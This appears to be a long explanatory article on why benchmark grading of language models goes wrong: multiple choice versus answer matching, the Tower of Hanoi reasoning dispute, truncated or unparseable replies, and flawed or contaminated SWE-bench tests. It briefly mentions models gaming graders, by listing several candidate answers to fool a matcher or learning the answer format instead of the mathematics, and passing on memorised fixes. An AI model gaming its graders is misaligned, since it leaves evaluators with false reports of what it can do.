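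The last two rows use a method called answer matching. The model under test answers without seeing options, and a second model, given the reference answer, checks whether the reply means the same thing. A matcher may only have to recognise that "one half" and "0.5" are equal, whereas a judge without the reference has to determine whether the reply is correct, which can be almost as hard as solving the problem. This is why a matcher could outperform a judge with about 400 times as many parameters (the internal values that training adjusts).

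Of the errors that ordinary multiple choice made, 85% were false passes. The true/false variant put the model's accuracy at about 50%, close to the 52% from answer matching, because its false passes and false failures nearly cancelled out, as they do at the turning point in the formula for grader error. But its π of 0.43 means that it was often wrong about which questions the model could answer.

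The comparison somewhat favors matching, because the matcher's grade and the true grade are for the same reply, while the multiple-choice pick comes from a separate run. Even two free-form runs of one model would disagree on some questions. Variation between runs cannot explain, however, why so many of the errors were false passes.

Many answers in MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, the highest-quality part of GPQA, are in words, which a program can't reliably check. Two of the researchers therefore graded about 800 replies from four models by hand for each benchmark. They kept the 493 MMLU-Pro and 126 GPQA-Diamond questions that both thought were clear without the options and had a single right answer. The best matchers agreed with a human grader about as well as the two humans agreed with each other. Judges without the reference answer agreed less with the human grades, and over 80% of the strong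 judges' errors were wrong answers marked as correct. Multiple choice agreed even less. On the GPQA-Diamond questions, scores fell by more than 20% across models when the options were removed, and the best models reached only 60%.

Answer matching does not work for every question. Questions like "Which of the following is correct?" can't be answered without the list of options, and others have several good answers that a single reference answer doesn't cover. Removing such questions cut the data by more than half and left relatively few questions in law, history and psychology. Summaries, translations and proofs need a different kind of grading.

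A model might also get a wrong answer past the matcher by listing several candidates, because the instructions that Chandak and colleagues used allow a reply to contain more than the reference answer. They did not test this, but they suggest reporting multiple-choice scores as well, because a model that did well only under matching would look suspicious. Like any model judge, a matcher also makes errors that the evaluator has to measure.

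### Removing the correct option

In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (*JAMA Network Open*, 2025), Bedi, Jiang and colleagues replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers" in 100 questions from MedQA, a standard medical benchmark. A clinician confirmed that the new option was correct for 68 of them. Six models then answered those 68 questions in their original and altered forms, reasoning step by step.

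All six models did worse on the changed questions. DeepSeek-R1 went from 63 correct answers to 57, o3-mini from 65 to 54, and Llama 3.3 70B from 55 to 29. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o each got 18 to 25 fewer right. If a doctor concludes that a patient needs only reassurance, and reassurance is not on the list, the doctor can choose "None of the other answers". A model that picks the most familiar option will choose a wrong treatment. Bedi and colleagues take the drop as a sign that the models were relying at least partly on pattern matching, and they argue that such systems should not work without human oversight.

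But some models avoid "none of the above" even when it is correct. In *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B got only 3.2% right on one set of general-knowledge questions whose answer was "None of the Above", usually choosing a well-known name instead. In a study of bladder images, *Multimodal Large Language Models for Cystoscopic Image Interpretation and Bladder Lesion Classification*, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose "none of the above" for fewer than 28% of the images for which it was correct. A model might therefore know the right treatment and still be marked wrong, which would make part of the drop a false failure.

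This reluctance is not universal. When Eltahir and colleagues added a "none of these" option to reading questions, Gemini 3.6 Flash chose it for 27% of the questions that did have an answer on the list. Asking the medical questions without options would help to separate the two explanations, because a model that writes "reassurance" without seeing any options, but does not choose "None of the other answers", has the relevant medical knowledge. No doctors took the altered test, so nobody knows how far human scores would have fallen.

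### The same question in several formats

In *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model that answers a question in one format can answer it in another. They rewrote 11,842 multiple-choice questions as true/false, fill-in-the-blank and open questions. They wrote three wordings of each question in each format and counted a format as solved if the model got at least two of the three right. GLM4-9B, a small model, solved 77% of the test questions in at least one format but only 12% in all four.

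The gap between 77% and 12% exaggerates the inconsistency, because random guessing would solve half of the true/false versions. GLM4-9B's results by format are easier to interpret. It solved 48% of the questions as multiple choice and 27% as open questions. Further training on multiple-choice questions raised its multiple-choice score to 53%, but its open-question score stayed at 27%. A developer who tracked only multiple choice would have recorded an improvement that most users would not notice. The larger GLM4-32B was more consistent and solved 26% of the questions in all four formats, so the strongest current models may have less of this problem.

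Commercial chatbots also score higher when they are given answer options. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) tested six chatbots on 150 questions about the news in April 2026. They got 86.9% right with five options and, depending on the grader, 70% to 71% with none.

Multiple choice can also make a model look worse than it is. *ClinEdge* (2026) tested seven models on six patient cases, asking the same clinical question about the same images in both multiple-choice and open-ended form. Whether a model passed depended on the format in 16 of 42 comparisons. In six of these, the model passed only with multiple choice, and in the other ten, it passed only when it wrote its own answer. One case of degeneration in the neck accounted for six of those ten. All seven models answered it correctly in their own words, but only one picked the right option. Six cases are too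 few to establish which format is harder in medicine, but they show that a multiple-choice score is not always an upper limit on what a model can do.

### Can the rankings be right when the scores are wrong?

Multiple choice gives the same grade every time, avoids relying on a model judge that could be fooled or biased, and produces fewer replies that a program cannot read. But it has largely lost its cost advantage. When Chandak and colleagues ran 17 models on GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro, answer matching cost no more than multiple choice, and less with some matchers. Most of the cost came from generating the models' responses, and the models wrote more when given options. They typically solved the problem first and, if their answer was not listed, tried again or went through the options one by one.

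A more general defence is that a benchmark can rank models correctly even if its scores are off. Moritz Hardt, one of the researchers behind answer matching, argues this in an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, *the emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*. Scores often change from one dataset to another, he writes, but rankings tend to hold, and he regards rankings as the main scientific product of benchmarks. The best evidence comes from image recognition. Stanford AIMS Lab's *compass and certificate* describes new test sets that researchers built in 2019 for ImageNet, an image benchmark. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the order of the models barely changed.

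Hardt doubts that this stability extends to the large collections of tasks that people now use to compare language models. These models train on huge and mostly unknown samples of the internet, so a weaker model may have seen more material that resembles the test. An experiment in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) supports this explanation. Models ranked differently on two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and MathQA, but the rankings became much more alike after each model received the same kind of preparation for the test.

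Asking the same questions in a different format is a harder test of the defence. In the comparison of 17 models, the ranks of several changed by a statistically significant margin when they had to write their answers. On MMLU-Pro, Gemma 3 27B and a version of Llama 70B trained on another model's outputs fell considerably. WizardLM 2 and Llama 4 Scout dropped on GPQA-Diamond, while models built mainly for chat, such as GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, tended to rise. The GPQA-Diamond subset has only 126 questions, so small changes in its ranking mean little, but the large ones are hard to attribute to chance.

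Eltahir and colleagues found more stable rankings. The correlation between models' ranks under ordinary multiple choice and their ranks with pooled options, where 1 is a perfect match, was between 0.87 and 0.97 on four text benchmarks and between 0.65 and 0.82 on three image and video benchmarks. The models that changed places had similar multiple-choice scores but different amounts of elimination credit. On QuALITY, gpt-oss-120b led Gemma 3 12B by 3.5 points under ordinary multiple choice but fell behind it with pooled options. On the image benchmark MMMU-Pro, InternVL3-8B dropped from fourth place to last of nine.

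Hardt's argument therefore holds best for models that are far apart in ability. A multiple-choice test will usually show that a leading model is better than one from three years ago. It is much less dependable when two scores are within a few points, which is common when a developer compares two versions of the same model. A hospital also cannot learn from a ranking whether the top-ranked model is good enough to use.

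Some evaluators already use answer matching. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* describes an "equality checker", a language model that compares replies with reference answers. Humanity's Last Exam, where most questions have no answer options, uses the same kind of matching.

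## Failures created by the test: cut-off outputs and unsolvable puzzles

Most of the errors in multiple-choice grading were false passes, but tests also record false failures, for example when a puzzle has no solution or a program cannot read the reply. A widely publicised dispute over such errors began in June 2025, when researchers at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*. The paper (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reported that reasoning models solve small puzzles but fail almost completely once the puzzles pass a certain size.

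### Writing out every move

One of the four puzzles was the Tower of Hanoi. It has three pegs and N discs, stacked by size on the first peg. The solver moves one disc at a time, never putting a larger disc on a smaller one, until the whole stack is on the third peg. This requires moving the N − 1 smaller discs to the spare peg, moving the largest disc to the third peg, and then moving the smaller discs on top of it. Each extra disc therefore doubles the minimum number of moves and adds one, which gives a minimum of 2^N − 1. Five discs take 31 moves, eight take 255, ten take 1,023 and 15 take 32,767.

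The researchers prompted the model to list every move. A program then simulated the moves and passed the solution only if every move was legal and the discs ended up in the right place. The researchers collected 25 replies per model for each puzzle size, with a limit of 64,000 tokens.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the five-disc puzzle almost every time, but the reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight discs. As the puzzles grew, the models' reasoning got longer up to a point and then shorter, even though it was mostly well below the output limit. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that current models may face fundamental barriers to general reasoning.

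### Output limits and impossible crossings

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) objected that the test did not distinguish the ability to reason from the ability to write out a long list of moves. At about ten tokens per move, a 12-disc solution takes roughly 41,000 tokens and a 13-disc solution roughly 82,000. A 15-disc solution would need about five times the output limit, so no model could have passed, whatever its reasoning ability. The paper also cites a reply in which a model stopped listing moves "to avoid making this too long".

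The river-crossing puzzle had a worse problem, because the Apple team included versions that have no solution. Pairs of actors and agents must cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) gives the limits. A boat for two people can take at most three pairs across, a boat for three can take at most five, and a boat for four or more can take any number. The Apple team's unsolvable versions had six or more pairs and a boat for three.

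The grader accepted only a working list of crossings. A model that correctly replied that the puzzle was impossible would have scored zero, the same as one that invented an illegal solution, so the score does not distinguish a correct answer from a real failure.

A computer search could have caught this before the test. With six pairs, each of the 12 people and the boat is on one of two banks, so there are at most 2^13, or 8,192, arrangements to search. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) used this kind of exhaustive search to verify the solution lengths of its puzzles.

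### What survives of the collapse

In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues removed the Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 discs and the crossings with more than five pairs. The collapse remained, because it had started at smaller sizes. Lawsen accepts that most models failed before nine discs, well short of the token limit, but suggests that they chose to stop early.

Stopping early doesn't explain illegal moves, though. In the eight-disc puzzle, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 or 50 of 255. With ten discs, it came within about the first 100 of 1,023 moves.

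Later re-runs also suggest that the output limit did not cause the collapse. Su, Marques and colleagues (2025), in *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, repeated the Hanoi test with up to eight discs, and the collapse recurred even though no output was cut off. They then gave two models a tool that moved one disc at a time, showed the new position and blocked illegal moves. The models did even worse and often went round in loops. Each of these results comes from a single run, but Dellibarda Varela and colleagues ran ten trials at each puzzle size with another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model still failed consistently at around eight discs, even when asked for only a few moves at a time.

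A small, constant error rate per move could produce a similar collapse without any loss of understanding. If a model gets each move right with probability p, it gets all 2^N − 1 moves of an N-disc puzzle right with probability p^(2^N − 1). At p = 0.999, that is 77% for eight discs, 36% for ten and under 2% for 12. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) makes the same argument and describes a system built on language models that completed the 20-disc puzzle, which takes over a million moves, without a mistake.

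A constant error rate per move does not fit the Apple results, however. A first error around move 40 or 50 implies that about 2% of moves were wrong. At that rate, a model would solve the five-disc puzzle only about half the time, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet nearly always solved it. This rough estimate suggests that the models made more errors per move as the number of discs grew.

The evidence for a fundamental barrier is weaker. Lawsen asked several models for a program that prints the solution to the 15-disc Tower of Hanoi, and they nearly always wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens. Lawsen ran few trials, however, and Shojaee and colleagues reply that such programs are probably in the models' training data. A model may also know the method well enough to write the program but be unable to carry out the steps itself.

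The team's own main evidence is that models did no better when the prompt included a method for solving the puzzle. But the models probably already knew the method for Hanoi. The team repeated the experiment on Checker Jumping, in which two rows of pieces have to swap places. The method they supplied for that puzzle was a trial-and-error search, so a model that followed it still had to find the solution.

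The river-crossing results also vary by model. The Apple team's models mostly failed with three or more pairs, although three pairs need only 11 crossings in a boat for two. Gemini 2.5 Pro had little trouble with a boat for two, and it solved puzzles with up to 100 pairs and a boat for four. Those larger puzzles are easier than their size suggests, because the model only has to repeat one routine in which two pairs cross and one pair brings the boat back. Gemini struggled most with five pairs and a boat for three, a puzzle that can be solved in very few ways.

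So the failures on small, solvable puzzles were real, but they show only that certain models from 2025 could not solve these puzzles reliably, not that reasoning models in general cannot. A test of nine puzzles from April 2026 found sharp drops in newer models too, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 Pro. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) interpret an abrupt drop as a sign of shallow pattern matching, but the formula they give for steady slips also predicts one. Their published checker for Checker Jumping could also miss failures, because it accepts illegal moves in which a piece jumps over another of its own colour.

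*LEAD* (2026) uses a more informative design. The prompt supplies the best strategy, and the model writes down each move and the resulting position. The grader can then tell whether the model chose a wrong move or lost track of the pieces.

### Replies that end before the answer

Output limits also affect ordinary benchmarks. Evaluators set them because long replies cost money and take time, and because a shared limit seems to treat all models alike. Yang and Hou (2026), in *Accuracy Hides How Language Models Fail*, tested this in July 2026 by giving 150 MATH questions to three Qwen and two DeepSeek models.

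With a limit of 2,048 tokens, 49 of the 450 Qwen outputs (10.9%) ended without a final answer, compared with 5 of the 300 DeepSeek outputs (1.7%). When Yang and Hou raised DeepSeek's limit to 8,192 tokens, all of its outputs included a final answer. The shorter limit could therefore have lowered Qwen's accuracy by up to 11 percentage points and DeepSeek's by less than two. On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, the shorter limit cut off none of the 750 outputs.

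With a longer output limit, DeepSeek got three of its five unfinished questions right and two wrong, so the cut-offs had hidden mistakes as well as correct answers. Yang and Hou did not run Qwen on MATH with the longer limit, so nobody knows how many of its 49 unfinished answers would have been right. If a product has the same limit, its users will also get no answer, which is a real failure for them but not evidence that the model can't do the mathematics.

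The researchers also checked whether finished answers had been wrongly marked as failures. A program that compared answers with the key had put DeepSeek 7.9 points behind Qwen at the 2,048-token limit. Three model judges reviewed 164 answers that the program had failed, some of them from the run with the longer limit, and unanimously accepted 118. With these corrections, DeepSeek was 6.9 points ahead.

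But the judges had reviewed 70 of DeepSeek's 75 failures at the shorter limit and only 24 of Qwen's 77, so DeepSeek had far more chances to gain points. The ranking of the two families remains uncertain. Correcting false failures more thoroughly for one model than for another can introduce a new bias.

### Answers that a program cannot read

Some replies contain a correct answer that the extractor misses. Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026), in *BERT-as-a-Judge*, measured how often this happens with 36 openly available models on 15 benchmarks. They told each model to end its reply with "Final answer:" followed by its answer, and a program searched for that phrase. They then compared the program's grades with those of a model judge, which had agreed with human annotators on 97.5% of 3,212 replies.

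The results for four of the models on MATH show two separate problems. The extractor may find no answer, or it may find one and fail to match it with the answer key.

| Model | Replies with no readable answer | Points lost to unreadable answers | Points lost to failed matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 14B | 3.2% | 1.5 | 26.8 |
| Llama-3 8B | 18.5% | 2.4 | 17.5 |
| Gemma-3 1B | 47.5% | 13.3 | 15.5 |
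| Llama-3 70B | 92.1% | 71.5 | 1.6 |

The program could read fewer than 8% of Llama-3 70B's replies, so it could not have given the model a score above 8%. According to the judge, the model answered at least 73% of the questions correctly. The error moved Llama-3 70B down 16 places in the ranking of 36 models, while the smaller Llama-3 8B moved up slightly.

Grading can be wrong even when few replies are unreadable. The program found an answer in nearly all of Phi-4 14B's replies but still lowered its score by 28 points. Also, not every unreadable reply is a false failure. Most of the unreadable replies from Gemma-3 1B were not correct, and some may have been cut off, since the limit was again 2,048 tokens.

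Following a format is useful, particularly when another program has to read the output, but demanding it too strictly can create failures. When the prompt allowed only the final-answer line, with no working, the models' average score on GSM8K fell from 73.6% to 43.1%. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues instead trained a small model to match answers. It agreed with the judge on 93.7% of MATH replies, compared with 73.3% for the text-matching program.

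### How false failures hide real ones

False failures may seem the safer kind of error, because they make a model look worse than it is. But they also make its real failures harder to find, especially when it has few of them. Suppose a grader wrongly rejects 10% of sound answers and catches every real failure. For every 1,000 answers, it records:

| True success rate | Real failures | False failures | Share of recorded failures that are false |
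|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 50 | 9% |
| 90% | 100 | 90 | 47% |
| 98% | 20 | 98 | 83% |

A developer who reads ten of the best model's recorded failures can expect to find fewer than two real ones. If one of the 20 real failures is dangerous, the developer will probably miss it. Progress is also hard to see, because an update that halves the real failures from 20 to 10 lowers the recorded total only from 118 to 109, which could easily be mistaken for random variation between runs.

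False failures also mislead developers about what to fix. A developer who trusted Llama-3 70B's MATH score might train the model on more mathematics, when the main problem was that the grader couldn't parse its answers. If the developer instead used that grader's scores to train the model, the quickest way to raise the score would be to teach it to write "Final answer:", which could leave its mathematical mistakes uncorrected. Unit tests that reject correct code can misdirect training in the same way.

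Yang and Hou recommend recording how each output ended, and whether it contained a readable answer, before anyone grades it. If evaluators list Qwen's 49 unfinished replies separately, a developer can see that those questions need a longer limit to show whether the model would have got them wrong.

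## Unit tests as graders: the SWE-bench case

A program that compares text with an answer key may reject a correct answer because of how the model wrote it. When the task is to write code, evaluators can run the code instead. In SWE-bench, the best-known benchmark of this kind, models repair real software and unit tests grade each repair. The tests have still passed some repairs that don't work and rejected some that do.

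### How a repaired bug becomes a task

GitHub is a website where programmers develop software together. A user who finds a bug in a project reports it in an "issue". Someone with a fix proposes it in a "pull request", often with new tests to show that the bug is gone. The project's maintainers review the proposal and merge it into the code if they are satisfied.

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) turned this record into a benchmark, *SWE-bench*. They collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's tests. They then ran each pull request's tests on the code before and after the fix, and kept the task only if at least one test failed before and passed after, which left 2,294 tasks.

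The model receives the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the fix, which averages 438,000 lines. It does not see the tests. It writes a patch (a set of edits to the code), and the grader applies the patch and runs two sets of tests:

- Fail-to-pass tests fail on the original code and should pass once the bug is gone.
- Pass-to-pass tests already pass and should still do so, which shows that the patch has not broken anything else. The median task has 51 of them.

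The model solves the task only if every test in both sets passes. In 2023 the best model, Claude 2, solved about 2% of the tasks.

Some of those early failures came from flaws in the benchmark, because the issue was too vague or the tests were too specific. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the tasks, with three engineers on each task, and published the 500 that passed as SWE-bench Verified. Developers soon reported their scores on it in most major model launches. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped using the benchmark 18 months later.

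Unit tests are useful as graders because they are inexpensive, don't depend on anyone's opinion of what good code looks like, and in principle accept any solution that works. But the programmers who wrote these tests were checking one particular fix that they could see, rather than trying to sort good repairs from bad ones among hundreds that strangers might write.

### Broken repairs that pass

One SWE-bench task comes from SymPy, a mathematics library. With automatic evaluation switched off, the library raised an error about imaginary coordinates when creating the point (1, 2), which has none. A coding agent called CodeStory wrote a patch that skipped the check for imaginary coordinates whenever evaluation was off. The error disappeared and the tests passed, but the library then accepted points that did have imaginary coordinates. The human fix had corrected the check itself.

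In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) re-examined the passing patches of three coding agents on SWE-bench Verified. The benchmark's grader runs only the test files that the original pull request changed. When the researchers also ran each project's other tests, 7.8% of the passing patches failed.

They also generated new tests to compare each patch with the human fix, and 29.6% of the passing patches behaved differently from it. Different behavior isn't always wrong, so they examined 77 of these patches by hand and judged 28.6% of them certainly wrong. They estimate that about 11% of all passing patches were wrong, and that counting them as correct raised the agents' scores by about six percentage points.

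Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) later found a higher share in *SWE-ABS*. They strengthened the tests for about half of the 500 tasks and re-graded 11,041 passing patches from the 30 top-ranked agents. The new tests rejected 2,184 of them, or 20%. The leading agent dropped to fifth place as its score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%.

The number of those 2,184 patches that were really broken depends on how much a programmer should be expected to handle beyond what the task states. One task asked for a change in how Django, a toolkit for building websites, passes a database password to another program. The human fix converted the password to text first, in case it was stored as a number. The original tests tried only a text password, so 25 patches without the conversion passed. They would crash on a numeric password, which is a real bug, but an engineer could reasonably object that numeric passwords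 were not in the request.

### What project maintainers would accept

Most projects also require more than working code. In March 2026, METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, reported how often maintainers would merge AI-written changes. Four maintainers of three SWE-bench projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 such changes from five models, covering 95 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Of these, 265 had passed the automatic grader. The maintainers knew that some changes came from people and some from models, but not which.

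Reviewers are inconsistent and sometimes reject good work. To allow for this, METR also gave the maintainers 47 human-written fixes that the projects had once merged. The maintainers accepted 68% of them. METR then divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68, so a model whose changes the maintainers would merge on 34% of tasks scores 50%. The acceptance rate was on average 34.9 points below the automatic score before this adjustment and 24.2 points below it afterwards.

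Those two gaps imply that the models passed the automatic grader on about 58% of the tasks and that maintainers would have merged their changes on about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment. Maintainers would therefore have rejected about six in ten of the passing changes, or about four in ten with the adjustment. METR summarizes this as "roughly half".

The 68% is uncertain because it comes from only 47 changes. A standard 95% interval runs from about 55% to 81%, which would put the adjusted gap between 16 and 30 points, large even at the low end. The gap also varied by project, from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest.

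The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. Some rejected changes did not fix the bug or had bugs of their own, some broke other code, and some worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. The first two kinds are false passes by any standard. The third kind is a false pass only if people read the score as the share of issues that an agent could resolve to a maintainer's satisfaction. The tests were not meant to measure style, so the third kind is a problem of construct validity. The mix of reasons also differed between models, with GPT-5 having considerably more trouble with code quality than the Anthropic models did.

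METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of acceptable work. Human programmers usually revise a change after review, whereas the agents had one attempt and no feedback. Better instructions might also have fixed many of the style problems. The study was lenient in one way, because the maintainers ignored the lack of new tests, which they would normally require. The newest model tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is now several generations old. Joel Becker, one of the researchers, expects fast progress to close even large gaps of this kind, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*.

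Part of the gap appears even when a program does all the grading, so reviewers' opinions cannot explain all of it. *SWE-Gate* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) took requirements from real code reviews and wrote a separate test for each. In one review, a contributor to Pydantic, a data-checking library, had added a feature by changing a public format that other people's programs relied on. The reviewer asked for an extra parameter instead, so that existing programs would keep working. Either version would pass a test of the feature alone. Across 303 tasks built around requirements like this, four models produced 644 repairs that passed the ordinary tests, and 221 of them (34%) broke the requirement. The bugs in these tasks were artificial.

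Figures from everyday use look better. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) reports that projects merged 71% of 33,596 pull requests by coding agents on GitHub. But users choose which jobs to give agents and can discard bad results before anyone else sees them. Many of the jobs were also easier than fixing bugs. The merge rate was 84% for documentation and 64% for fixes.

Merging does not prove quality either. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) followed 6,774 merged changes by agents and found that the odds of a later fix were 1.62 times those for human changes in the same projects. The changes that later needed fixing looked much like the others when they were merged, so maintainers had little warning.

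### Correct repairs that fail

The same tests also reject correct solutions. For its February 2026 audit, OpenAI ran its model o3 on SWE-bench Verified 64 times and selected the 138 tasks that o3 did not solve consistently. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem they reported. The reviewers found serious flaws in the tests or description of 82 of the tasks (59.4%).

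In 49 tasks the tests were too narrow because they required one particular way of writing the solution. In one of these tasks, the issue was a request for Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, to show type information in its diagrams. The human fix included a new function named `get_annotation`, and the tests import that function by name, although the issue never mentions it. A model that solves the problem with a function of any other name fails before the tests start.

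In another 26 tasks, the tests were too wide, meaning they checked for things nobody had asked for. One pull request to SymPy fixed three separate bugs in a function. The task describes only one of them, but the tests cover all three, so models often fixed the described bug and still failed. The other seven flawed tasks had various problems.

It would be a mistake to conclude that 59% of the benchmark is flawed. OpenAI chose the 138 tasks because a model kept failing them, and a task that rejects correct answers is much more likely to end up in that group. The safe calculation counts only the flaws that the reviewers found:

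82 / 500 = 16.4%

If the reviewers were right, this is a minimum, because nobody audited the other 362 tasks. If 5% of those had similar flaws, the total would be about 20% of all 500 tasks. The audit was also unlikely to find tests that are too lenient, because models pass such tasks easily, so they would rarely have been among the 138.

An earlier report for the research group Epoch AI, *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025), put the share of flawed tasks much lower, at 5% to 10%. Brand and Denain examined 40 of the 85 tasks that none of five leading agents had solved, and judged 14 invalid. Applying that 35% rate to all 85 tasks gives about 6% of the benchmark. Assuming that tasks solved by only one or two agents were invalid at the same rate raises the estimate to 10%.

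OpenAI's reviewers called a larger share of the tasks they examined flawed. The larger number of tasks alone does not explain the difference, because at Brand and Denain's rate of 35%, the flawed tasks among OpenAI's 138 would make up only about 10% of the benchmark. OpenAI's share may be higher because more people examined each task, or because its reviewers had a different idea of what a programmer should be able to infer from an issue.

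METR found even fewer false failures. Maintainers in its study reviewed 31 patches, from 27 issues, that the automatic grader had rejected, and would have accepted a patch for only one issue. With so few cases, the true rate could be as high as 19%. METR also asked a narrower question, whether these rejected patches were good. A task can have an unfair test even if every patch submitted for it was bad.

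The false failures limit what the score can show about strong models. A model that solved every sound task and none of the 82 flawed ones would score 83.6%. The best published score at the time of the audit was 80.9%, up only six points in six months. Much of what remained unsolved was close to impossible, so the slowdown could easily have been mistaken for a limit on the models' abilities.

The false failures may also have roughly cancelled out the false passes. Stronger tests lowered the leading agent's score by 16.6 points in the study by Yu and colleagues, and unfair tests may have lowered its original score by a similar amount.

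### Models that had already seen the fix

Every fix in SWE-bench was public before the benchmark existed, and developers train models on public code, so a model may have seen the fixes during training. Researchers call this contamination. A model that has memorized a fix can reproduce it without working out what was wrong. The repair works, so it should pass the tests. But people read the score as evidence that the model can repair bugs it has not seen, and a model that passes every test may still be unable to do that.

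In 2023, Jimenez and colleagues compared models' performance on SWE-bench tasks from before and after the start of that year and found little difference for most models. They took this as a sign that models were unlikely to pass by recalling later versions of the code. But the best model in that comparison solved fewer than 5% of the tasks, so there were hardly any successes for memory to explain.

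OpenAI first noticed the problem when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had identified as almost impossible. The tests for one task require a new Django parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue does not ask for. In its reasoning, the model recalled that Django had introduced a parameter of that name around version 4.1, so it added one.

OpenAI then had GPT-5 prompt three models about every task in SWE-bench Verified, with up to 15 turns to vary its approach. GPT-5 had the answers, so a second model checked that it had not revealed too much. GPT-5.2 was given a fragment of one issue and produced the exact condition that the human fix had added. Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and function for another fix and reproduced a programmer's comment from it word for word. Gemini 3 Flash was given only a task's identification number and reproduced details of the issue and the fix.

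This shows that all three models had seen at least some of the answers. OpenAI published its clearest examples but no count, and a model that can recite a fix when questioned might still have solved the task without having seen the fix.

Memorization and unfair tests make each other worse. A model that remembers the release notes can pass the `edit_only` task, which a capable programmer who has never seen the Django fix will fail. On tasks like these, a higher score mostly reflects more exposure during training. OpenAI concluded that improvements on SWE-bench Verified no longer showed real improvements in programming and urged other developers to stop reporting the score.

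In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) disguised the projects to find out how much models gain from familiarity with them. They reworded the issues, reordered and rewrote some of the code without changing what it did, and renamed files and functions, so that Django's `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`. The grader translated each patch back and ran the usual tests.

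| Model | Tasks | Solved, original | Solved, disguised |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | all 500 | 72.8% | 66.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | all 500 | 44.6% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | all 500 | 46.8% | 35.6% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 300 with the strongest signs of recall | 56.7% | 42.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 110 newer than the model | 17.3% | 17.3% |

Changing the names caused most of the drop in performance, while rewording the issue had almost no effect. The models also had to explore much more. On one Django task, an agent took 37 steps with the familiar names and 217 with the new ones to arrive at the same patch.

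Strange names might lower scores simply by making code harder to read. The last row tests this with tasks that GPT-5.4-mini could not have seen in training, and there the disguise made no difference to its score. But the model solved only 19 of the 110 tasks, so a drop as steep as the one on SWE-bench Verified would have been only four or five tasks, which chance could easily hide. Familiarity with a codebase is also not always an unfair advantage, because many programmers work on Django and benefit from a model that knows it well. That familiarity is less useful to a company whose own code is private.

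Another approach is to remove the suspect tasks. When *BenchChecker* (2026) did this, the scores of the ten leading agents on SWE-bench Verified fell by up to 11.8% of their original value. On tasks that would take a person one to four hours, all ten scores fell by more than 20%. Memory probably matters most on hard tasks because a strong model can solve the easy ones without it. According to *SWE Atlas* (2026), Anthropic also screened several SWE-bench versions for signs of memorisation when it released Opus 4.7 and left the flagged problems out of its headline scores.

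### The replacement had similar flaws

When OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark from the data company Scale AI. According to CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, it has 731 public tasks in Python, Go, TypeScript and JavaScript. OpenAI had found some contamination in SWE-Bench Pro too, but less than in Verified, and no model could reproduce a complete fix from memory.

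One day later, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argued against the switch. It reported an audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks, done with Claude's help, in which the most common fault was tests that were too lenient. One task asks for a way to register on a web forum with an invitation and no email address, but both of its tests supply an email address. Another task has a different fault. The benchmark copied its tests from a time when the project mistakenly treated "is not one of" as "is one of", so a model has to reproduce the mistake to pass.

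OpenAI's own audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, followed in July. It notes that the best pass rate on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious based on the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts. These tasks then went through two separate reviews. In the first, AI agents ran the code and investigated each task several times, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the benchmark). In the second, five engineers examined each task and formed their own view before seeing the filter's analysis. They judged 249 broken (34.1%).

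These percentages are shares of all 731 tasks, so they are comparable to the 16.4% for SWE-bench Verified, not to the 59.4%. They are closer to minimums than to full counts because neither review covered the 445 tasks that passed the filter.

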